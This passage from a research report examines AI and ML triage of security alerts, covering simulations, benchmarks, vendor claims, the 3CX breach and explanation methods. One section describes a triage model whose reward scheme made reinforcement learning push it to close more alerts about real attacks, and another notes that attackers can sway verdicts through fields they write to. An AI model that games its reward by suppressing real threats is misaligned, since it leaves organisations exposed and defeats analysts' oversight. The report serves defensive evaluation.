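Canale wrote 16 of the attack types before tuning the detection rules and the other 10 afterwards. The full system detected 88% of attacks from the first 16 types (113 of 128) but only 17% of those from the other 10 (14 of 81).

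Most of the loss occurred before the language model received any input. The tuned rules on their own had a recall of 85% on the earlier types but only 22% on the later ones. As part of the tuning, the system learned which rules fired on which users and devices during harmless activity, and added exceptions to silence them. Some of the 67 undetected attacks may therefore have set off a silenced rule or left a signal below the threshold, while others produced no signal to suppress. The later types may also have been harder to detect.

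Training a triage model raises the same problem, because a SOC has labels only for attacks it has already recognised. Canale trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on labelled alerts that included none of the ten later attack types, then tested it on 83 alerts about attacks of those types. After one pass through the training data, the model wrongly closed 36% of those 83 alerts.

Canale then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers to each alert and training favours those that earn higher rewards. In all six training runs, the model wrongly closed more alerts about unfamiliar attacks than before, with rates between 43% and 86%. Wrong closures of alerts about familiar attacks also rose, from 11% to between 14% and 34%. A second pass through the labelled examples worked better, reducing wrong closures to 13% for unfamiliar attacks and 2% for familiar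 ones, while the model still closed 89% of the false positives.

The reward scheme may explain why reinforcement learning made the model close more:

| | Model closes the alert | Model refers it to an analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless activity | +1 | 0 |
| Real attack | −1 | +0.5 |

If *p* is the probability that an alert concerns an attack, the average reward for closing it is (1 − *p*) − *p*, or 1 − 2*p*. The average reward for referring it is 0.5*p*. Closing has the higher average reward whenever *p* is below 0.4, so a model that maximised its reward would close an alert with a 39% chance of concerning an attack, which few SOCs would accept.

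Canale tested this explanation by making the penalty for closing an attack five times as large, which lowers the break-even point to about 15%. Wrong closures of unfamiliar attack alerts fell from 57% to 43% in one run but rose from 68% to 70% in the other, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. One reason for the mixed results may be that the training method rescales rewards within each group of answers, which cancels out the size of the penalty when a group contains only two kinds of outcome.

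The six-out-of-six result is also narrow evidence that reinforcement learning is harmful, because only four of the ten later attack types reached the triage stage, and 56 of the 83 test alerts concerned one of them, the use of emergency access when there was no emergency. When Canale trained the model on all the attack types, reinforcement learning reduced wrong closures from 27% of attack alerts to 16%.

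In the full system, the small model lost 15 of the 25 exposed attacks after one pass of training on labelled data, four after reinforcement learning and none after two passes of training on labelled data. The confidence threshold gave no protection because the model always reported a confidence of 0.9, which met the threshold.

Attackers can also influence a verdict directly, because some of a triage model's input text comes from fields they can write to.

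### What the simulation cannot show

A simulation with known attacks can show how a system misses them and how replacing one part changes the results, but it can't measure how often a real SOC's tools close alerts about real attacks. That rate depends on how many attacks occur, how stealthy they are, what the organisation logs and what its staff normally do, all of which are design choices in this study.

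Some of the simulation's design choices make detection easier than it would be in practice. Every system in the simulated company keeps complete logs, and reliable tables link each person to their devices and accounts. The company has 200 people and faces about 49 attacks a day. For these reasons, Canale describes the positive results as best cases.

A test on real data supports that caution. Canale ran the detection methods on 58 days of sign-in logs from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which include an attack by a red team (testers who act as intruders). With a limit of 100 false positives a day, only one alert contained evidence of the attack, covering 19 of 169 malicious cases. The logs came from a single source and had no tables linking people to devices, so they may represent the opposite extreme.

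It is harder to say whether the language model would close a larger or smaller share of attacks in practice. Real attackers may leave fewer traces than simulated ones, but a real SOC can give the model more history and local knowledge.

### Tests on labelled alerts

*Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification* (Rieger, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a small study that used real detection tools. The researchers, at the University of Gloucestershire, built a laboratory network of six virtual machines and attacked it with standard testing tools. They also recorded false positives from normal operation and from staged mistakes, such as an administrator mistyping a password. From 65,567 alerts they selected 178, of which 104 concerned attacks and 74 did not.

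Eight language models then each labelled every alert as a true or false positive. Each model received one alert at a time, with a two-sentence instruction and no examples, and could not search for more evidence. Nobody closed any alerts, so the third column below shows how many attack alerts a SOC would suppress if it closed everything that the model labelled a false positive.

| Model | Recall | Attack alerts labelled false positive (of 104) | Harmless alerts labelled false positive (of 74) |
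|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 96.2% | 4 | 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.2% | 5 | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 6 | 22 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 93.3% | 7 | 49 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 92.3% | 8 | 34 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.7% | 18 | 33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.2% | 31 | 52 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 55.8% | 46 | 66 |

Recall can be as misleading as accuracy. Olmo 3 ranks first on recall because it called 167 of the 178 alerts attacks, so it would have closed only 11, four of them wrongly. DeepSeek-Reasoner would have removed nearly all the noise, but also 46 of the 104 attack alerts. GPT-4.5 Preview had the best balance between removing noise and keeping attack alerts, but OpenAI has since withdrawn it. All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better.

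A much simpler method beat the language models overall. Rieger and colleagues trained a linear support vector machine, which here gives a weight to each word in the alert. It reached 89% recall and wrongly flagged only 13.5% of the harmless alerts, compared with 33.8% for GPT-4.5 Preview. The comparison favours the classifier because it learned from labelled alerts from the same laboratory, while the language models saw no examples. As in the simulation, a system tuned on familiar attacks may do much worse on new ones.

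The models also gave each alert a priority. Of the 30 alerts of high or critical severity, DeepSeek-Reasoner gave 63% a lower priority, GPT-4.1 53% and GPT-4o mini 17%. Olmo 3 downgraded none, but it rated 153 of all 178 alerts high or critical, which would leave analysts with almost the same queue as before.

These priority results are weaker evidence than the true-or-false labels because Rieger and colleagues treated the detection tool's severity number as the correct priority. A model that ranked an alert lower than the tool did might have been right, so the figures measure disagreement with the tool more than they measure danger.

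Recent models, at least, do better when they can examine the evidence themselves. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) presents SIABench, a benchmark in which an agent uses command-line tools to do a junior analyst's work. It contains 135 alerts to triage, some real and some false, and 25 full investigations with 229 questions. The researchers tested 11 models, four of which have openly available weights. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 clearly outperformed older models across the benchmark, especially on complex tasks, though the researchers still saw much room for improvement.

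The investigations came from public training sites, so models might have been trained on the published solutions. Jajodia and colleagues therefore reworded the scenarios, renamed the files, and tested models on exercises published after the models' training ended. They assumed that all the evidence is intact and available, so the benchmark does not cover wrong closures caused by missing logs. Another benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, examines how agents investigate.

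A set of 135 alerts is too small to check the error rates that vendors report. Even if a model labelled every alert correctly, its true error rate could still be as high as about 2% (at 95% confidence), which is above the 1.36% that Sophos reports for AACT.

### What 99.7% agreement measures

In August 2026, the security vendor Stellar Cyber announced that its triage software had reached the same verdict as human analysts 99.7% of the time. The company called the study independent. The figures come from 124 days of trials at its customers. Help Net Security's *Stellar Cyber’s Auto-Triage AI matches human analysts 99.7% of the time* states that they were taken from reports those customers submitted at the end.

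The announcement states that the software closed 64% of 138,475 alerts as false positives, which would be about 88,600 closures. Help Net Security's *Analysts got 19 minutes back every hour* gives the actual count as 8,047, which was 64% of the verdicts the software issued. The software must therefore have issued about 12,570 verdicts, which also fits the 1,875 alerts it escalated, reported as 15%.

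| | Number | Share of verdicts | Share of all alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts evaluated | 138,475 | | 100% |
| Verdicts issued | about 12,570 | 100% | 9.1% |
| Closed as false positives | 8,047 | 64% | 5.8% |
| Escalated as real threats | 1,875 | 15% | 1.4% |
| Logged as informational | about 2,650 | 21% | 1.9% |

A heading in the announcement uses a third denominator: "64% of False Positives closed; 15% of True Positives escalated". Read literally, the second figure would mean that the software failed to escalate 85% of real attacks, which is presumably not what Stellar Cyber meant.

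If the 64% does refer to verdicts, about 126,000 alerts received none. One possible reason is that, by default, the software gives verdicts only to alerts in critical cases (groups of related alerts with a severity score of at least 75), according to the product's manual, Stellar Cyber's *Alert Auto Triage*. The trials may have used other settings. But if nobody read the alerts without verdicts, they were suppressed too, and the agreement figure doesn't measure how many of them were about real attacks.

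For the alerts that did get a verdict, 99.7% agreement could be strong evidence. It would mean about 38 disagreements in 12,570 verdicts. If analysts judged every alert correctly and independently, and all 1,875 escalations were real, recall would be about 98% even if all 38 disagreements were attacks that the software had closed.

The weak point is that the analysts' judgements may not have been independent of the software's. In the product, an analyst sees the software's verdict and findings before confirming or overriding them, which invites automation bias. Stellar Cyber advises analysts to prioritise alerts marked as true positives or inconclusive, although it also recommends regular review of the false-positive verdicts. If analysts worked this way during the trials, they gave the closed alerts the least attention.

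When the software and the analysts make the same error, the agreement rate doesn't fall. Suppose that 5% of the 8,047 closed alerts, about 400, were about real attacks that the analysts also judged harmless. The software would then have caught 1,875 of roughly 2,280 attacks, a recall of 82%, but the agreement rate would still be 99.7%.

CrowdStrike's *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage* reports a figure closer to what a SOC needs. The company tested its system on real Windows alerts kept out of training. At the confidence level it uses for automatic closing, 98% of the false-positive verdicts were correct, so the false omission rate was about 2%. The system could close 64.8% of the false positives at that level.

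The 98% and 99.7% figures measure different things, so the lower one isn't necessarily worse. The harm from a 2% false omission rate (the share of closed alerts that were real) depends on the base rate (the share of all alerts that are real). If 1,000 of 10,000 alerts were real, the system would close about 5,830 harmless alerts and 119 real ones (12% of the real alerts). If only 20 were real, closing alerts at random would be correct 99.8% of the time, which is better than the system's 98%. To find out which case applies, a SOC has to review a sample of its closed alerts, as Sophos does with AACT.

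## What would an analyst need to see to verify a suppression?

Reviewing a sample of closed alerts helps only if the reviewer can tell which ones were closed correctly. To verify a verdict, the reviewer has to check it against evidence that could show it to be wrong. The reviewer has much less to check when the verdict is benign than when it is malicious.

### Why a benign verdict is harder to check

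A triage model can support a malicious verdict by citing an event. If it flags the account in the Singapore example as controlled by an intruder, it can cite the log entry that shows the account starting to forward mail to an outside address. An analyst can open that entry and ask the employee about it. If the entry doesn't exist, or the employee set up the forwarding, the verdict loses its support.

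A benign verdict usually means that no intrusion occurred, which no single log entry can confirm. That conclusion depends on every log that could have held a trace of an intruder, on whether those logs covered the right systems and hours, and on how well the software searched them.

The value of an empty search depends on how likely it was to find something. Let *p* be the probability of an attack before the search, and *d* the probability that the search would find a trace if the attack were real. If harmless activity never leaves such a trace, then:

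probability of an attack after an empty search = p(1 − d) ÷ (1 − pd)

Suppose that one in ten logins like the Singapore one involves a stolen password, and that nine in ten intruders leave a trace in the mail log. An empty search of a complete mail log lowers the probability of an attack from 10% to 1.1%. If nobody had switched on mail logging, *d* would be zero and the probability would still be 10%, but the analyst would see the same "no results" on the screen.

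Malicious and benign verdicts differ only in degree. A malicious verdict may also take local knowledge to confirm, because an event that looks incriminating can have an innocent explanation. A benign verdict can rest on a positive fact, which is what Expel's agent looks for, but that fact has to account for everything suspicious. A flight booking would explain why the account signed in from Singapore, but not why it had signed in from Leeds 40 minutes earlier. A VPN record could explain both if it showed that the employee's laptop was already in a Singapore hotel at 9:00 and was connecting through the company's relay in Leeds. Even then, a thief using the laptop would leave the same record.

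### What the record has to contain

Suppose that an agent closed the Singapore alert because of that VPN record. To check the closure, an analyst needs six things:

| What the analyst needs | Example |
|---|---|
| A record of the suppression | An entry for the closed alert in a list that analysts can search |
| The component that acted | The triage agent, rather than a tuning exception or a severity filter |
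| The evidence examined and the evidence unavailable | Sign-in and VPN logs from 8:00 to 10:00; the mail log did not respond |
| The deciding fact | The laptop was connecting from Singapore through the Leeds relay at 9:00 |
| A change that would have reversed the verdict | No VPN connection at 9:00, or a 9:40 sign-in from an unknown device |
| A route to the raw records | The original log entries and the searches that found them |

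Alahmadi and colleagues derived five properties of a useful alarm from their interviews, including that it is reliable, is explainable and comes with context. These properties describe alarms that reach an analyst, but some suppressions leave no alert at all.

The Singapore alert could have disappeared at several points, so the analyst needs to know which component suppressed it. If a faulty tuning exception removed the alert before it reached the agent, running the agent again would not reveal the mistake.

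An empty search result can mean that nothing happened, that the log did not cover the system in question, or that the query was wrong. To tell these apart, the analyst needs the query, the period it covered and a list of any sources that failed to respond. Wei and colleagues' multi-agent system, CORTEX, logs every tool call, so a reviewer can reconstruct which searches ran. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that incomplete information from the tools can affect CORTEX's verdicts. But because CORTEX counts "undetermined" alerts as non-actionable, a failed search can lead to the same outcome as a thorough search that found nothing. Knowing which logs should exist is also hard. In Alahmadi and colleagues' survey, 15 of 20 practitioners agreed that keeping up with network changes is difficult but necessary for diagnosing an alert.

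An analyst who can see which fact decided the verdict, and what change would have reversed it, can judge whether the decision rested on relevant evidence. In the risk-scoring example, the system would have produced an alert if the impossible-travel rule had fired less often. An analyst who knew this could see that the suppression depended on other employees' travel, which is weak evidence about this employee.

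The raw records matter because a verdict can be wrong even when every event it cites is real, as in Canale's simulation. A reviewer has to be able to search beyond the cited events in less time than a new investigation would take, or the record of the verdict saves no work.

### Explaining the model and explaining the event

An explanation of a closed alert can describe how the software reached its verdict or what happened on the network. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) makes the same distinction in its account of fidelity, the requirement that an explanation be true of what it describes. The paper says that an explanation of the model's decision logic must present factors as decisive only if they really were, and that an explanation of the source evidence must let a reader trace each claim back to that evidence.

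AACT, the Sophos system, learns from analysts' past decisions. An explanation of its output might read, "This alert scored low because analysts investigated only 5% of similar ones." That could be faithful, meaning that it reports what actually determined the score. But it would be equally faithful for an alert about a stolen account, because the figure describes how analysts treated earlier alerts. The VPN record explains the event itself, and it would help an analyst judge the login even if the model had never used it.

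An analyst deciding about one login mainly needs an explanation of the event. If the software was wrong to close the alert, the SOC also needs to know how it reached that decision, because other alerts may have disappeared for the same reason. Attribution methods explain the model by estimating how much each input contributed to a score.

### Do explanations help only when people can check them?

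Fok and Weld (2023) make the best-known argument for judging explanations by whether people can check them, in *In Search of Verifiability*. They ask why explanations so rarely produce "complementary performance", in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone. They argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's recommendation.

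Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. An AI judges whether a route leads from the entrance to the exit. If it answers only yes or no, a person must trust the answer, ignore it or solve the maze themselves. If the AI also draws its route, the person can check the line in seconds, accept the answer when the line is valid and solve only the remaining mazes. This can work even with a poor AI. Fok and Weld imagine a person who classifies images with 80% accuracy and an AI with only 10% accuracy. If the person can always tell when the AI is right, their combined accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%.

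The maze also shows why benign verdicts are hard to verify. A valid route proves that the maze can be solved, but an invalid one doesn't prove that it can't, because another route may exist. Fok and Weld call this one-sided verifiability. A verdict that an intruder got in resembles the claim that the maze can be solved, while a benign verdict resembles the claim that it can't.

Suppose the AI in the maze example must say which of three exits is nearest. Fok and Weld predict that drawing the route to the chosen exit would not help people much, but that drawing the shortest route to each exit would, because people could then compare the routes. They did not test this. Similarly, a suppressed alert might be easier to verify if the software showed what it found when it checked for a stolen password, as well as its evidence of legitimate travel.

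Fok and Weld's evidence is a table of 29 decision tasks from published experiments. The explanations allowed verification in five of them, including mazes and trivia questions, and all five produced complementary performance. Of the 24 tasks where the explanations did not allow verification, 21 produced no complementary performance, and in the other three, people did as well with only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Every task fits their argument, but they decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known, and there were only five successes. None of the tasks was alert triage, and in the closest one, fraud detection, the explanations did not help.

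Fok and Weld also argue that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than verifiability. A made-up rationale is good enough if it leads the person to conclusive evidence, while the exact weights of a large model are faithful but useless for checking an answer. The argument is less convincing for suppression, where a system can close thousands of alerts for one faulty reason. They accept that faithful explanations can help people debug a model and learn its limits over time.

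People can also have good grounds for accepting a verdict they haven't checked. Fok and Weld call reliance on an AI appropriate when the AI is more likely than the person to be right, even if the AI turns out to be wrong in that case. A SOC could accept most closures on those grounds if it had measured how often they were wrong.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) disputes the main claim. It argues that verifiability is the same as usefulness only when an explanation directly reveals the truth, as the route through the maze does. An explanation can also help by being correlated with the truth. Suppose an agent's benign verdicts are wrong 1% of the time when every log is available and 10% of the time when one is missing. A note that the mail log was missing doesn't prove whether the Singapore login was benign, but an analyst with time to review only a few alerts should start with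 that alert.

The objection is sound in principle. Fok and Weld partly anticipate it by treating verifiability as a matter of degree, and they expect that a line covering 90% of the route would still help. But *Explanations are a Means to an End* considers what an explanation could add in theory, while Fok and Weld were trying to account for what people had actually done with explanations. To benefit from the note about the mail log, analysts would have to know that missing logs are associated with wrong verdicts, and then act on that knowledge.

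Recent experiments with language models mostly support Fok and Weld on how people behave. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large controlled experiment from 2025 in which explanations alone made people rely more on the model's answers, whether those were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources or when the explanations were visibly inconsistent.

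Supplying evidence isn't always enough. In the user study *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants checked answers faster and no less accurately when given either retrieved passages or explanations written by a language model. But they became more willing to accept answers the AI had synthesised when given the written explanations, possibly because such answers were hard to check. *VArify* (2026) cites a study in which even experts put too much trust in wrong answers that came with a helpful-looking diagram.

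All this evidence comes from people who could see the AI's answer, whereas a SOC analyst has to find the suppressed alert before any explanation can help.

### 3CX: a week of correct warnings

In March 2023, attackers hid malware in an update to the desktop app of 3CX, a company that makes software for internet phone calls. They had broken into the system 3CX used to build the app, so the update carried the company's digital signature, which identifies a program's publisher. People, not triage models, dismissed the warnings that followed, but the case still shows what can go wrong when somebody checks a benign verdict against the wrong evidence.

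SentinelOne, a security company, began to see a spike in detections of 3CX's app on 22 March. SentinelOne's software blocked the installers and quarantined them by default. That day a customer posted the warning on 3CX's forum and asked whether other antivirus products were raising it too. Goodin (2023), in *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious but took no action*, quotes the thread. The post listed suspicious behaviour, including injecting code into another process's memory, and gave the file's location and hash, a fingerprint that identifies the exact file. Other customers reported the same warning, but they soon decided it was a false positive and created exceptions so that the app could run.

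More reports followed on Friday 24 March and the following Monday and Tuesday. On Tuesday, a customer who had applied the same fix wrote that they did "not like defaulting to trust". A few minutes later, 3CX's support staff joined the thread for the first time and advised customers to raise the matter with SentinelOne.

3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, told CyberScoop on 30 March that he had seen an alert the week before but did not take it very seriously, because security tools often flag calling apps (*‘They outsmarted us.’ 3CX CEO acknowledges mistakes handling potential supply chain cyberattack*). The company did its own check by uploading the app to VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus engines, and none of them flagged it. Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023) quotes an email in which Galea adds that the company checked again a few days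 later and got the same result.

On 29 March CrowdStrike observed the signed app contacting servers the attackers controlled. In a few cases, the attackers were operating infected machines by hand. CrowdStrike's public warning that day persuaded 3CX, but customers could still download the infected installers from 3CX's website until the evening, according to Tenable's *3CX Desktop App for Windows and macOS Reportedly Compromised* (2023). 3CX's *security incident update* begins with a third party's report on 29 March and does not mention the earlier warnings.

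People saw and dismissed the first warnings, so those were not suppressed alerts. The exceptions, however, could suppress later warnings about the same app.

A reviewer would have had some of the necessary information. The forum thread recorded what customers had decided, and anyone could identify the file from its hash. Galea later gave the facts behind 3CX's decision, but the support replies that Goodin quotes do not mention the VirusTotal check, so customers who read them could not have questioned it.

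The main weakness was the evidence. A clean VirusTotal result meant that no engine recognised the file as malicious, which is also what to expect from newly written malware. The second scan repeated the first test and did not examine the injected code that SentinelOne had reported. The signature did not help either, because 3CX itself had published the infected version. Huntress' *3cx voip software compromise supply chain threats* (2023) found that one of the two tampered files inside the app also carried a Microsoft signature. No one in the quoted exchanges said what would have changed their mind, and the verdict did not change during several more days of matching reports.

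A search of the network logs would have been falsely reassuring too. Elastic found that the malware waited seven days before contacting the attackers' servers. During that week, *d* was zero for any search for such contact, even in complete logs, because the contact had not happened yet. Benign verdicts therefore need a date, and some need to be checked again later.

Elastic published searches that could expose the malware sooner, such as one for files without a trusted signature that the app loaded from its own folder. It wrote them after researchers had analysed the malware, so it would be unfair to expect a customer to have run them all on 22 March. A customer could still have left the quarantine in place until SentinelOne explained the injected code. Elastic advised against creating exceptions for these alerts.

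Vuksan (2026), in *Faster Isn't the Same as Right*, uses the 3CX breach to argue that AI agents need stronger evidence before they close alerts. An agent that relied on a scan like VirusTotal's could wrongly close a similar alert in seconds, though the case doesn't show how often agents do this.

*False positive EDR System Alert*, another thread on 3CX's forum, shows the same error more plainly. Staff marked a customer's alert as a false positive because they had received no update and no similar reports. The customer's silence was hardly evidence that the alert was false, though it may well have been. 3CX now has a forum section for such alerts, *Security / Anti Virus Alerts*, where staff promise to raise them with the security company concerned.

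People at Target also dismissed a correct warning in 2013, but there is less to check. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the security team may have been sceptical of the alarm, which the tool had rated high-risk, but they do not report what evidence, if any, the Minneapolis team examined before ignoring it. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had switched that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues consider this a common choice, because false positives make SOCs wary of letting software take actions that could disrupt the business.

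## What do feature scores, counterfactuals and event graphs show about a benign verdict?

Several methods can show which fact decided a trained model's verdict and what change would have reversed it. SHAP and LIME give each input, or feature, a score for how much it moved the output. A counterfactual is a small change to the inputs that flips the verdict. Graph explanations mark the events and connections that influenced the model most. All of these methods explain the model, so an explanation can be faithful to the model even when the model is wrong about the event. Most published examples in security research explain alerts that the software raised.

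### One suppressed alert, input by input

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) gives each input a share of the difference between the model's score for this alert and its average score. It calculates the shares using a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players.

Suppose a company computer triggers an alert by connecting to an address that the company's machines rarely contact. The computer sends little traffic and is on a list of machines authorised to scan the network for weaknesses. A triage model estimates the probability that the alert reflects an attack, and the software displays the alert only if that probability is at least 20%.

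SHAP scores often add up in log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), rather than in probabilities. Tolay (2026), in *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, checked this for XGBoost, a widely used model made of decision trees, and the scores matched the model's log-odds to within five millionths. For the scanner alert, they might look like this:

| Input | Share | Running total (log-odds) | Probability of an attack |
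|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | −2.0 | 12% |
| Rare destination | +1.6 | −0.4 | 40% |
| Listed as an authorised scanner | −2.1 | −2.5 | 8% |
| Low traffic | −0.4 | −2.9 | 5% |

The listing decided the verdict. Without it the total would be −0.8, a probability of 31%, and an analyst would have seen the alert.

To find one input's share, SHAP measures how much the score changes when that input joins a set of the others, then averages over all possible sets. *What Does Normal Even Mean?* (2025), a study of harmless traffic in intrusion datasets, gives the formula:

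share of input *j* = sum over every set *S* without *j* of [|*S*|! × (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *M*!] × [*f*(*S* and *j*) − *f*(*S*)]

*M* is the number of inputs, |*S*| is the number in *S*, and *f*(*S*) is the model's score when only the inputs in *S* are available. The fraction is the proportion of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in *S* come before *j*.

The averaging matters when inputs interact. Suppose that the listing lowers the score more when the destination is rare:

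| Order | Rare destination | Scanner listing |
|---|---|---|
| Destination first | +2.1 | −2.6 |
| Listing first | +1.1 | −1.6 |
| Average | +1.6 | −2.1 |

The shares are the same as before, but without the listing this model would give −2.0 + 2.1 − 0.4 = −0.3, a probability of 43% instead of 31%. The software has to run the model again to calculate the result for a changed input.

Even a perfect calculation cannot show that the verdict is right, because the model received the listing as a fact and had no evidence that the computer was running an authorised scan at that moment. The list may be out of date, and an intruder who takes over a scanner also benefits from its listing. To check the verdict, an analyst would need the scanner's own job log, to see whether a scan was running and whether it covered the rare destination. *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic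 Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar limit on SHAP in forensic reports. The scores measure a statistical relationship between inputs and predictions, and cannot prove malicious intent on their own.

Some benign verdicts have no deciding input. The baseline in the example is 12%, which is below the display threshold, so the software would suppress an alert with nothing unusual about it. *Explainable and Resilient ML-Based Physical-Layer Attack Detectors* (2025) reports a baseline of about 10% in every case it analysed, so the detectors returned "no attack" when they were uncertain.

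A model can miss an attack in this way if it lacks the input that would have exposed it. *Explainable Machine Learning for Cyberattack Identification from Traffic Flows* (2025) applied SHAP to the errors of a model that looks for hacked road-traffic signals. In the hacks it missed, no measure of congestion stood out as abnormal. The researchers concluded that the model needed other inputs, such as irregular signal timing. They could do so because they knew the signals had been hacked. An analyst who saw similarly flat scores for a suppressed alert would not know whether an attack had occurred.

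### Nearby alerts and reversed verdicts

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many altered copies of an alert and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. For the scanner alert, LIME would probably give the listing a large negative coefficient, but the formula describes the model only for alerts similar to this one.

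Some of the copies may describe traffic that no network could carry. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) gives rules that altered traffic can break. For example, certain flags exist only in TCP, so a copy that sets one of them on other traffic is impossible. The model still returns a score for that copy, and the score affects the explanation. SHAP has the same problem when it fills in missing inputs with values from other records.

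A counterfactual is easier to read. A 20% probability is −1.39 in log-odds, so the scanner alert needed another 1.51 to appear on an analyst's screen. Taking the computer off the scanner list would add 2.1, which is enough, but replacing low traffic with average traffic would add only 0.4. The counterfactual is "if this computer were not on the scanner list, you would have seen the alert". From this, the analyst knows which record to check.

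Security researchers usually use counterfactuals to explain raised alerts rather than suppressed ones. *Tabular Diffusion based Actionable Counterfactual Explanations for Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) starts from activity that a model has classified as an intrusion and generates a similar record that the model would classify as normal, with the aim of deriving rules for blocking attacks. Counterfactuals for either kind of alert have to balance simplicity and realism. One that changes very few inputs is easy to understand but may describe traffic that never occurs, while a realistic one may change so many inputs that nobody can tell which mattered.

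Logic-based methods look for the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the verdict, whatever values the other inputs take. If a rare destination can add at most 1.6 to the scanner alert's score and heavy traffic at most 0.5, the highest possible score for a listed computer is −2.0 + 1.6 + 0.5 − 2.1 = −2.0, or 12%. The listing alone guarantees suppression, so on these inputs no alert about a listed scanner could reach an analyst. SHAP's −2.1 does not show this, though it may be the most useful fact about the model for a SOC.

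### Real alerts from a university SOC

*Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification* (Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations on alerts from the SOC at Tallinn University of Technology. The alerts covered 60 days in early 2022 and came from Suricata, an open-source tool that matches network traffic against written signatures. Software had grouped similar alerts, and people had labelled each group "important" or "irrelevant". The irrelevant groups included false positives and low-priority threats, such as scans for old vulnerabilities.

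The researchers drew 10,000 groups labelled important and 10,000 labelled irrelevant, and trained a neural network called an LSTM on 80% of them. It misclassified 15 of the other 4,000. Fourteen were irrelevant groups that it classified as important, and one was an important group that it classified as irrelevant, which a SOC could have suppressed. The test is easier than live work because half of its groups were important.

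Kalakoti and colleagues then compared four explanation methods on 2,000 test alerts: SHAP, LIME and two methods designed for neural networks, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. Integrated gradients moves step by step from a reference input to the real one and adds up how strongly each feature affects the output along the way. DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activity on the alert with its activity on a reference input.

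To measure fidelity, the researchers replaced random groups of inputs with neutral values and checked whether the output changed as much as the scores predicted. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match. To measure stability, they compared each explanation with those of very similar alerts and recorded the largest difference. They also asked SOC analysts which inputs matter most in judging an alert, and counted how many of the five they named were in each method's top five.

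| Method | Fidelity (higher is better) | Largest change between similar alerts (lower is better) | Analysts' inputs in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.76 | 0.0008 | 68% |
| LIME | 0.42 | 0.36 | 53% |
| SHAP | 0.40 | 0.02 | 47% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.18 | 0.18 | 34% |

DeepLIFT did best on all three. The first two columns are useful evidence of whether the explanations are faithful. The last column is weaker evidence, because a method that listed the analysts' five inputs for every alert would score 100% without examining the model. A faithful explanation would also score lower if it showed that the model relied on a bad reason.

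The analysts' part ended with that list. They did not check individual explanations, so the study does not show whether an explanation would have helped anyone find the important alert that the model classified as irrelevant. All the worked examples explain alerts labelled important, and the averages combine both verdicts. In one example, LIME counted a label of "at most 1.00" from the grouping software as evidence that the alert was important, but that label can only be 0 or 1, so the condition holds for every alert.

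### A bank that explains its benign verdicts

The Dutch bank ING uses SHAP daily to explain benign verdicts as well as malicious ones. *Finding Harmony in the Noise* (Roelofs, Barbaro and colleagues, 2024) describes a layer that collects alerts from four detection systems and combines each employee's alerts for the day. An XGBoost model with 32 inputs then predicts whether those alerts indicate an attack. In production the layer typically passes on two or three alerts a day. Each verdict comes with a chart of SHAP scores, partly because auditors want an understandable reason for every discarded alert.

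The published chart for a correct benign verdict starts at 4.9 in log-odds and falls to −9.3. These are its largest contributions:

| Input | Value in the chart | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of content requested from websites | 0 | −4.56 |
| Alerts from the endpoint tool | 0 | −1.34 |
| Change in the endpoint tool's alert count | 0 | −1.28 |
| Ratio of incoming to total web traffic | 3 | −1.22 |
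| Rare browser or program identifiers | 15 | −1.04 |
| Important alerts from the endpoint tool | 0 | −1.00 |

The four inputs with a value of zero account for 8.2 of the 14.2 points, or 58%. Three of them come from the endpoint tool, which monitors the employee's computer. Like an empty log search, a zero from this tool means little if an intruder has switched it off. Some of the values are also hard to interpret. By the researchers' definitions, the change in the alert count cannot be below 1 and the traffic ratio cannot exceed 1, so the chart probably uses a different scale. To check the verdict, an analyst would first have to find out what the zeros meant.

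The explanation also depends on the chart's starting point. Here that is a log-odds score of 4.9, or a 99% probability of an attack, so the comparison group probably consisted mostly of attacks. The chart therefore shows how this day differed from an attack, mostly in what it lacked. A chart that started from an ordinary working day could put quite different inputs at the top.

Roelofs and colleagues tested the system on a month of real data with a four-day exercise by the bank's red team. The system detected the attack on the third and fourth days but judged the first two benign, when the red team was mostly gathering information and set off only three alerts one day and two the next. The SHAP charts for those two days would have been ideal for testing whether analysts can spot a wrong benign verdict, but the published benign chart explains a correct one. Security staff liked the charts,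 but that does not show they could use them to catch errors.

The model did much better in validation, where it found all 592 attacks, but this is weak evidence of how well it would detect new ones. The researchers generated thousands of artificial examples from only 12 real ones before dividing the data, so the validation attacks were closely related to those in the training set.

### Events as a graph

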